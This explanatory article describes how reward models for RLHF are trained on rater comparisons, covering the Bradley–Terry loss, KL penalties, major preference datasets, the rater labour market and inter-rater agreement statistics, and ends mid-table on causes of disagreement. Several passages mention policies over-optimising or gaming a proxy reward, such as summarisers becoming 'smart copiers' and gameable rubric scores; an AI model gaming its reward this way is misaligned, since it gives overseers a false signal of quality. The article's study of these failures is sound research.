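# Reward models trained on expert and crowdworker judgements: quality control and known failures

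## What is a reward model, and why train one on human judgements?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, an estimate of how highly people would rate that answer. Developers of language models use this number as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system makes many attempts, gets a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. To train the reward model, developers ask raters to compare answers, then fit the model to the raters' choices. The raters may be crowdworkers hired online for general tasks or experts in the subject. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is mostly useful for open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers and no automatic test of quality.

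In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows how two leading chatbots responded in February 2025 to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and asks which poem is better. An answer key can't settle this because it would have to contain every good goldfish poem, including those nobody has written yet. A test suite (a set of small programs that each check one property of an output) helps slightly more because it can count lines and look for the word "goldfish", but plenty of bad poems would pass. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the accompanying textbook, Lambert gives a variant of the request that also requires every sentence to start with the letter g. A program can check that rule perfectly, but the rule has very little to do with whether the poem is good.

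Requests of this sort are common. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models. About 57% were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites 56.4% for open-ended generation in more recent use, but the categories differ, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

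Researchers did try answer keys on such tasks. In summarisation they usually used ROUGE, a metric that counts the overlap in wording between a machine's summary and one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with the judgements of human raters. On pairs of summaries from an ordinary fine-tuned model, ROUGE agreed with the raters about 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On pairs from the paper's better model, agreement fell to about 50%, roughly the level of chance.

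People can judge answers, often including ones they could not write themselves, but reinforcement learning can require too many judgements for people to make them all. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used two million sampled answers in their reinforcement learning. Reading those at half a minute each would take a person about 16,700 hours. For the simpler of their tasks, they instead paid for 5,000 human comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used it to score the two million answers.

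### The pipeline

The standard template is the 2022 work by Ouyang and colleagues that produced the InstructGPT models. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, on answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy maps a situation to a choice of action. Here, the policy is the language model being trained, which maps a prompt to a probability distribution over answers.

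From there the work goes in four steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, mostly from the current policy or its close relatives.
2. Have raters compare them. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts.
3. Fit the scorer. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-word probabilities, and put in a layer that outputs one number.
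4. Train the policy against the scorer. The policy generates an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the finished answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) nudges the policy towards higher-scoring answers. No human looks at anything in this step.

Developers can then sample from the improved policy, collect new comparisons and repeat the process. When the InstructGPT team shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, because the 36 pairs from one ranking largely repeat each other. The team had to feed in all the pairs from a prompt together. They also used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, even for their policy of 175 billion, because training the larger reward model could be unstable.

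### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A comparison tells the developer which of two answers a rater chose, but the policy needs a score for each. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have used to rank sports teams. For answers A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

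Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over the dataset,

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

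with the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives one goldfish poem 1.2 and the other 0.2. The gap is 1, so the formula implies a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first poem. If the rater did choose it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose the other, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores towards each other much harder.

It may seem odd that the loss is not zero when the label agrees. But suppose 73% of raters really do prefer the first poem. Then a gap of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58, a gap of 2 gives 0.66, and no gap at all gives 0.69. The loss is lowest when the gap matches how people split, so overconfidence costs something even when the order is right. Real raters also slip on easy cases, which the plain formula all but rules out once the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given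 response was random. (A further assumption, that all raters share one set of preferences, is harder to patch.)

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt changes no predictions. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.2. A raw score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing a poem's score with a tax answer's score means very little.

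Reward modelling has far less data on each competitor than a sports ranking does. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a public chatbot league in which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches each. With that much data, a simple tally is enough to estimate each model's strength. In reward modelling, the competitors are individual answers, and each is typically compared only once. One comparison is too little to estimate an answer's score, so the reward model has to infer the score from the text, using whatever features separated winners from losers elsewhere in the data. This lets it score answers no rater has seen, but it also causes most of its errors, because the features that went with winning may not be the ones that made the answers good.

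### Training against the score

The field distinguishes between a gold reward and a proxy reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the current definitions. The gold reward encodes what people actually prefer and is never observed, while the proxy reward is the reward model's estimate of it, fitted to a finite number of comparisons. Training optimises the policy against the proxy reward. Experiments often use a large reward model as a stand-in for the gold reward so that researchers can measure both. With enough training, the gold reward can stall or fall while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

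The common precaution is to keep the policy near its starting point. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer drawn from the trained policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy would seldom have produced. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. In training, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

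$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

If training has made our first poem ten times as likely as before, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, which lowers the poem's reward from 1.2 to 0.97.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues add a third from their style tasks: raters judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. It is less clear how much the penalty does beyond slowing optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that it acted much like stopping training early, with no measurable gain in gold reward at a given KL distance,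 though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 6 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000. The method changes the output distribution very little for the compute it uses. Reinforcement learning requires a much larger KL divergence to get a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two.

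Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put answers in the right order, so Bradley–Terry probabilities are optional. This is plainly correct for best-of-n, where only the top-ranked answer matters. Under a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a reward gap of 1 multiplies the first poem's odds over the second by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

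In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote the reward in terms of the policy, so that the Bradley–Terry loss applies to the policy itself. Direct preference methods such as this fit the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop.

### From Atari to chatbots

The modern line of work began with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of these agents and pick the better clip in each pair. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

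Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in 2019. It worked well on the style tasks, where raters preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. It worked less well on summarisation, where models trained with 60,000 comparisons became what they called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source, possibly because some raters used copying as a quick check for accuracy. The next year, Stiennon and colleagues also trained models to summarise, but supervised the raters more closely and used about 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times the size.

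InstructGPT then extended the method from one task to nearly any request a customer might type. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These raters were among the roughly 40 contractors whose judgements had trained InstructGPT, but a separate group who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate.

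### Learned rewards in 2026

RLHF is no longer the only method used at this stage of training. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers now mostly use the program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that such a check returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and doesn't give flattering answers a higher score. It recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible and falling back on a learned reward for things like open-ended helpfulness. Rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a second language model applies to each answer, fall between the two. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes them as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks, though *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rubric score is still a proxy.

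*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) openly documents eight training stages that an Amazon team ran on a public base model. The team trained the model early on mathematics and coding, with automatic checks, then on instruction-following, with a rubric judge, then on tool use in three stages, and finally with RLHF. They put RLHF last because its reward is the easiest to game, and this placement limits how long the policy trains against it.

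That last stage, RLHF, raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2 from 38.6% to 53.0%, a gain the earlier stages had not produced. In this benchmark, a language model picks the better of two answers. Creative writing was also the only reported benchmark on which the finished model trailed the base model's official release, which scored 60.3%. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation for any stage. It is hard to tell from outside how far the leading commercial models still rely on new human judgements, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

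## Who gives the judgements, and in what form?

According to Lambert, developers often collect ratings of single answers in addition to the comparisons that train the reward model. Raters can also give judgements in other forms, but every form omits some information.

| Form | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two answers the rater prefers | How much better it is, and whether either answer is any good |
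| Graded preference | Which answer the rater prefers, and how strongly | Whether either answer is any good |
| Absolute rating | How good one answer is, say from 1 to 5 | Differences between answers with the same score |
| Rating by attribute | Separate scores for qualities such as correctness and clarity | How much each quality should count |
| Ranking | The order of several answers | The size of the gaps between them |
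| Written reasons | Why the rater judged as they did | A number to train on |

Raters often prefer one of two answers with the same score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA project, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had raters score two answers for helpfulness and then choose between them. When the helpfulness scores were equal, raters still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. The team had also tried to turn ratings into comparisons by subtracting one score from the other, but these comparisons made comparatively poor training data for Bradley–Terry models.

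Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison may itself be wrong, as long as the rejected one was worse. The NVIDIA raters could mark a pair as "neither response is valid", but the team left those judgements out of the reward model's training data.

Ties also cause problems. The InstructGPT team used its labelling screen to encourage raters to mark similar answers as tied, then dropped the ties before training. NVIDIA's form had no option for equally good answers, because the team wanted raters to look harder at small differences. Under the guidelines for the successor dataset, raters who find two answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. A "slightly better" rating in that dataset may therefore mean only that the answer was shorter, and if all the raters follow the rule, the pair goes into training as a real preference.

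HelpSteer2-Preference also tested which form of judgement helps a reward model most. The team trained several reward models from the same base model and scored them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model has to pick the better of two answers. The model trained on plain pairwise choices scored 91.5 overall. The score rose to 92.7 when the team multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". A model that predicted the helpfulness rating directly scored 93.0, and one that predicted all five attribute ratings scored 92.4. The lowest score was 88.1, from a model that learned to write out the raters' explanations before naming a winner. That score rose to 90.0 when the team removed the explanations.

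Most of these gaps are small, and a group of mostly the same researchers later abandoned RewardBench, partly because formatting revealed the right answer on some items. The safest conclusion is that ratings and comparisons train about equally good reward models when the data is clean. Written reasons may still help people check the data.

### Four documented collections

InstructGPT used a small collection of judgements from raters who worked closely with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues hired these contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, after a screening test. Customers wrote about 26,600 of the prompts for the reward model, and contractors wrote the other 6,600. For each prompt, a contractor scored every answer from 1 to 7, ticked yes-or-no boxes for things like harmful advice, and then ranked the answers. The team trained the reward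 model only on the rankings. Contractors could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. To save money, the team had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

The team told contractors labelling training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it asked for the reverse, since truthfulness and harmlessness were what the team "really care about". The finished policy was therefore graded by different priorities from those the reward model had learned. The contractors judged answers to other people's prompts without knowing what the customer wanted the text for. Of the nineteen who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about 90% agreed that the pay was fair.

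For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues recruited experienced US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and others on Upwork. Workers chatted with the model using prompts they wrote themselves. At each turn they saw two replies, picked one, and carried on from there. This gave about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Workers also marked how strong each preference was. The team discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

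Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they spot-checked workers' writing instead of their choices. They concentrated on the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, but told them that lying isn't helpful. The guess about good writers doesn't look very strong in hindsight, because the researchers' own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. Workers also often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have checked by clicking.

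For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful reply. The conversation continued from that reply, so it got worse as it went on. The researchers came to believe that this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have workers pick the better reply.

NVIDIA's team put more effort into checking each judgement. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Scale AI gave each pair of answers to between three and five raters, who worked independently. Each rater scored both answers on five attributes, chose a preference from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is), and wrote a justification. The team then filtered the results:

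1. Keep the three preferences closest to each other. From −3, −1, 2 and 3, this leaves −1, 2 and 3.
2. Drop the pair if those three still span more than two points, as they do here. This removed 10% of pairs.
3. Average the three and round to a whole number. The team set aside the pairs that came out at zero, which were 22% of the remainder.

The filter left 7,118 pairs. It removes mistakes but also pairs on which people have different tastes, and the numbers give no way to distinguish the two.

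The successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is much larger, with 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The prompts came from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, and 17 different language models wrote the answers. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and a company called Translated supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Science raters needed a relevant degree, coding raters needed work experience as software engineers, and language raters needed to be fluent. Raters for general prompts, which made up 46% of the dataset, faced no such requirement. About 57% of the general raters were in the United States. Of the coding raters, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

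The guidelines for this dataset are public, and they settle many questions that Anthropic had left to its workers. Raters should put helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and should weigh how much mistakes matter instead of counting them. In one example, about who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong should be rated above one that gets the date and city right but names the wrong team. Raters could search the web but could not use a language model.

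They also had to skip any prompt that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This is a serious gap for studying expert judgement, because a doctor's or lawyer's view of an answer is most valuable on those prompts.

The raters for other languages gave mostly mild preferences, while the general, science and coding raters gave mostly strong ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be more decisive, or that the prompts in other languages were easier. Neither explanation fits all the data, because Scale AI also ran HelpSteer2-Preference, where preferences clustered around zero, and the coding prompts came from the same source as those in other languages. If suppliers differ in this way, a loss that weights pairs by preference strength would give one supplier's raters more influence for no good reason.

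### From crowdwork to paid professionals

InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, and the market has changed a great deal since then. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports, citing internal documents, that the agencies now auditing OpenAI's trainers for use of AI manage more than 10,000 trainers. AI companies increasingly want people who can judge a contract or a diagnosis, which most general crowdworkers can't do. Sama, one of the older outsourcing firms and a former contractor for Meta and OpenAI, is closing (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Sama cites lawsuits as the reason, so its closure is only weak evidence that demand for general crowdwork has fallen.

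Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform, has the best public figures of any supplier. In a New York Times article that The Star republished as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the company says it pays more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors. This claim is plausible given a Mercor financial document that The Information reported on in July 2026, in a report summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and it paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. By June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, close to the company's figure for August.

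Comparable figures for the other large suppliers are harder to find. Josh Dzieza collected some of their claims in *You Could Be Next*, a 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 republished in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators, senior McKinsey consultants and musicians with platinum records. Scale AI's figure seems to include everyone signed up with the company, while Mercor's 30,000 includes only people who work in a given week, so comparing the two gives little indication of which company is larger.

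Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that rate to attorneys. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, gives $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives $150 or more. The copywriting advertisement that opens Dzieza's feature started at $45. People probably earn much less than these rates suggest. If Mercor pays $4 million a day to 30,000 people, the average is about $930 each per week, or roughly nine hours' work at $100 an hour. Wilkins, in *Short Changed*, reports that Mercor scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower pay.

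These sums also pay for work other than preference judgements. Many of the workers Dzieza interviewed write rubrics or ideal answers, or invent requests that a model will fail. Others judge answers, but no public source gives the split between the two kinds of work.

### How working conditions could affect the data

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, several of whom described projects that stopped without warning. One of them, whom he calls Katya, lost her first Mercor project within days of starting. She received a second offer on a Sunday evening, and the introductory call was 45 minutes after she signed. Her new task was to judge conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She worked until she had to sleep. Judgements made this way could be worse than those of a rested person who knows the task.

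Buyers' schedules may explain part of why raters get a rush of work and then none. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers expect to throw away more of the early batches, while the two sides are still working out what they want, and to get most of the benefit near the end. Buyers also want judgements on answers from their current models, so they can't easily stockpile judgements in advance.

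Time pressure is the clearest threat to quality. Almost everyone Dzieza spoke to said that projects became more demanding while time limits and pay fell. One retail specialist saw the limit for a task drop from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and began using chatbots to help, which Mercor forbids. Another worker switched off the monitoring software while he read the instructions, to look faster. Recorded working times are therefore a misleading way to find careless raters. The companies say the software is needed to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

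Raters also rarely know whom they are working for. Managers speak only of "the client", and contracts forbid workers who find out the client's name from telling even their colleagues. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of two rival suppliers have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, while Mercor's head denies helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Knowing what the data is for probably matters more to its quality than knowing the client's name. A rater who doesn't know whether a chatbot is for schoolchildren or bankers has to guess what tone is suitable. InstructGPT's contractors could ask the researchers such questions.

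Other workers then reviewed Katya's work, and some people's whole job is to grade rubrics that others have written. Review should catch errors, but it may also teach raters to predict what the reviewer will accept, in which case several apparently separate judgements are partly the reviewer's own. This is speculation, as are most claims about the effect of these conditions. Dzieza's interviews are good evidence of how people work, but they don't measure the accuracy of the judgements, and workers with complaints may have been more eager to talk.

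### What laboratories do not publish

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases, but they also have gaps. The HelpSteer3-Preference paper describes how the two suppliers set pay but gives no amounts, except that Translated says active raters earn at least their local minimum wage.

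Much less is public about the leading commercial models. In 2022, OpenAI published its contractors' numbers, nationalities and instructions, and Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons. But for a current model, outsiders generally can't learn how many people judged each answer, their qualifications, their instructions, or how much of their work the developer discarded. Some of this secrecy is contractual, since Lambert notes that suppliers' standard terms often prohibit buyers from releasing the data they have bought. Nearly all the detailed public evidence on how raters behave therefore comes from academic experiments and a few open datasets. The newest of the four collections here began in August 2024, with answers from models that are now far out of date.

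## How often do raters disagree, and why?

When two people compare the same pair of chatbot answers, they choose different winners roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Better management can reduce the disagreement that comes from carelessness, but not the disagreement that comes from real differences of opinion. A developer who confuses the two will either train on mistakes or throw away people's preferences. No single agreement figure separates them, and many published figures are hard to trust even as a measure of how much people disagree.

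### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that people can agree by luck: two raters who toss coins to choose between answers will match half the time. Cohen's kappa, which suits two raters and unordered categories, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

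Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of poems, and each picks the left-hand poem 50 times. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they agree on 73 pairs, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46.

Now suppose they mark 100 single answers as acceptable or not, and each accepts 93. Chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07², or about 0.87. If they agree on 90 answers, kappa is only 0.23. It is low because they hardly agree on which answers are bad, which is presumably what the ratings were meant to identify. Both reject the same 2 answers, and each rejects 5 more that the other accepts.

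In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how chatbots use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time but had a kappa of −0.010, because nearly all their labels were the same. In *CompOrca* (2026), which labels whether answers comply with requests, the labels were close to evenly split, and 96.7% agreement gave a kappa of 0.933. When labels are lopsided, raw agreement is weak evidence that raters are reliable. A low kappa on such labels doesn't prove that the raters were careless either, since it may depend on a handful of items.

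Fleiss' kappa measures agreement when every item has the same number of raters, even if different people rate different items. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, used it to measure agreement among three medical students who judged 2,800 answers to patients' questions about their hospital stays. Pairs of students agreed 76.5% of the time on whether an answer used evidence from the patient's notes, but kappa was only 0.222 because 82.6% of the labels were "yes". They agreed just 58.1% of the time on whether an answer addressed the question, yet kappa was higher, at 0.347.

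For ordered scores, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The penalty is usually the square of the gap, so a gap of six points counts 36 times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is the most flexible of these measures because it accepts any number of raters, missing judgements and most kinds of scale. This suits crowdwork, where each person sees a small part of the data.

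The intraclass correlation, which is used for numerical scores, estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. If one rater always scores a point lower than everyone else, some versions count this as disagreement and others don't. Versions for the average of several raters give higher values than those for a single rater. For example, 0.50 for one rater becomes 0.75 for the average of three. An intraclass correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

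### What the datasets report

The table below covers the early RLHF papers and newer work. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected the ratings that HelpSteer2-Preference later built on. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the individual judgements behind HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared outputs in text, images, video, audio and 3D. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether chatbots support their users' agency, and *SHARD* (2026) is about making answers both safe and helpful.

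| Year | Source | Task | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Pick the best of four texts | Freelancers | 38% on happy story continuations, 46% on summaries (chance is 25%) |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Pick the better of two summaries | Contractors | 72% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Rank several answers | Contractors | 72.6%; 77.3% in a separate group |
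| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Pick the better of two replies | Researchers against crowdworkers | About 63% |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Rate helpfulness on five levels | About 1,000 crowdworkers | Weighted kappa 0.465 at first, 0.791 after filtering |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Preferences inferred from those ratings | The same crowdworkers | Weighted kappa 0.389, disputed pairs included |
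| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Pick the better of two answers, or a tie | 189 crowdworkers | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Pick the better of two answers, and how strongly | Over 6,400 crowdworkers and specialists | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |
| 2025 | Jin and colleagues | Pick the better of two outputs on a written criterion, or a tie | Three PhD students | Alpha 0.701, with 15% of samples removed for lack of consensus |
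| 2025 | *HumanAgencyBench* | Assess one answer | 468 crowdworkers | Alpha 0.320, each rater against the mean of the others |
| 2025 | Soni and Demner-Fushman | Judge whether an answer addresses the question | Three medical students | 58.1%; Fleiss' kappa 0.347 |
| 2026 | *SHARD* | Pick the more helpful of two answers, or a tie | Three crowdworkers per pair | Kappa 0.48 |

If each side won about half the time, agreement of 72% or 73% is a kappa of about 0.45. Ziegler and colleagues' freelancers agreed much less, at about 0.17 and 0.28 after a similar correction for chance. Two of the researchers agreed 62% and 61% of the time on the same tasks, or a little under 0.5 after correction. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, hardly more than their contractors did. Careful people choosing between machine-written texts seem to reach a kappa of about 0.5, and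 it is hard to raise that much by finding more careful people.

Newer agreement figures are no higher than older ones unless the team filtered the data. Quality control may still have improved, because the scales vary too much for exact comparison and better answers probably differ less from one another. In HelpSteer2, the weighted kappa for coherence was only 0.169 before filtering and 0.428 after, probably because almost every answer was coherent and raters had few real differences to agree on.

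### How filtering flatters the figure

The figures near 0.9 exclude the worst disagreements. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues reused the filter from HelpSteer2-Preference and calculated kappa on the remaining judgements. They attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment and quality control as well as to this filter, but the filter would raise kappa even if the raters were useless.

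Discarding the answers on which raters disagree most can make agreement look much higher than it is. If three people score answers from 1 to 5 at random, their weighted kappa is zero. Dropping every answer on which their scores differ by more than two points leaves 52% of the answers, and the weighted kappa on those is 0.50.

A similar rule removed only about 10% of HelpSteer2's samples, so its raters were far from random. Removing those samples raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791. The earlier rise from 0.465 to 0.706 is harder to interpret because the team made several changes. It clarified how its guidelines applied to awkward cases, which should have produced real agreement, but it also removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the closest three judgements. In total, the team and its supplier discarded about half of all annotations.

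Omni-Reward has a similar problem. Its three raters, all authors of the paper, wrote criteria for comparing each pair of outputs and then judged the pair on each criterion. They discarded 23% of samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and a further 15% because they could not agree on a winner. Jin and colleagues do not state whether they calculated the alpha of 0.701 before or after removing that 15%. If it was after, the figure overstates how often the three agreed. Agreement was also easier to reach than on an ordinary preference. For a question about getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the raters judged which answer more strongly discouraged unethical behaviour, which is much narrower than judging which answer is better.

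Filtering can still be worthwhile if it improves the reward model, but it doesn't always. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts at filtering generally made the model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and dropping workers with poor agreement didn't help. Whether or not filtering helps, users still send the kinds of prompt it removed.

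### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed study of why raters disagree about chatbot answers. It uses MultiPref, which has four judgements on each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five on each of about 12,000. Its HelpSteer2 data includes the disputed pairs that the public release leaves out. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who *significantly* preferred it.

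The team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Unclear request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
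| Response style | Length | Whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
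| Refusals | Safety | Whether any physical discipline of a pet is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | One answer attempts a garbled sum and the other calls it impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
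| Genuine errors | Mistakes or broken output | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

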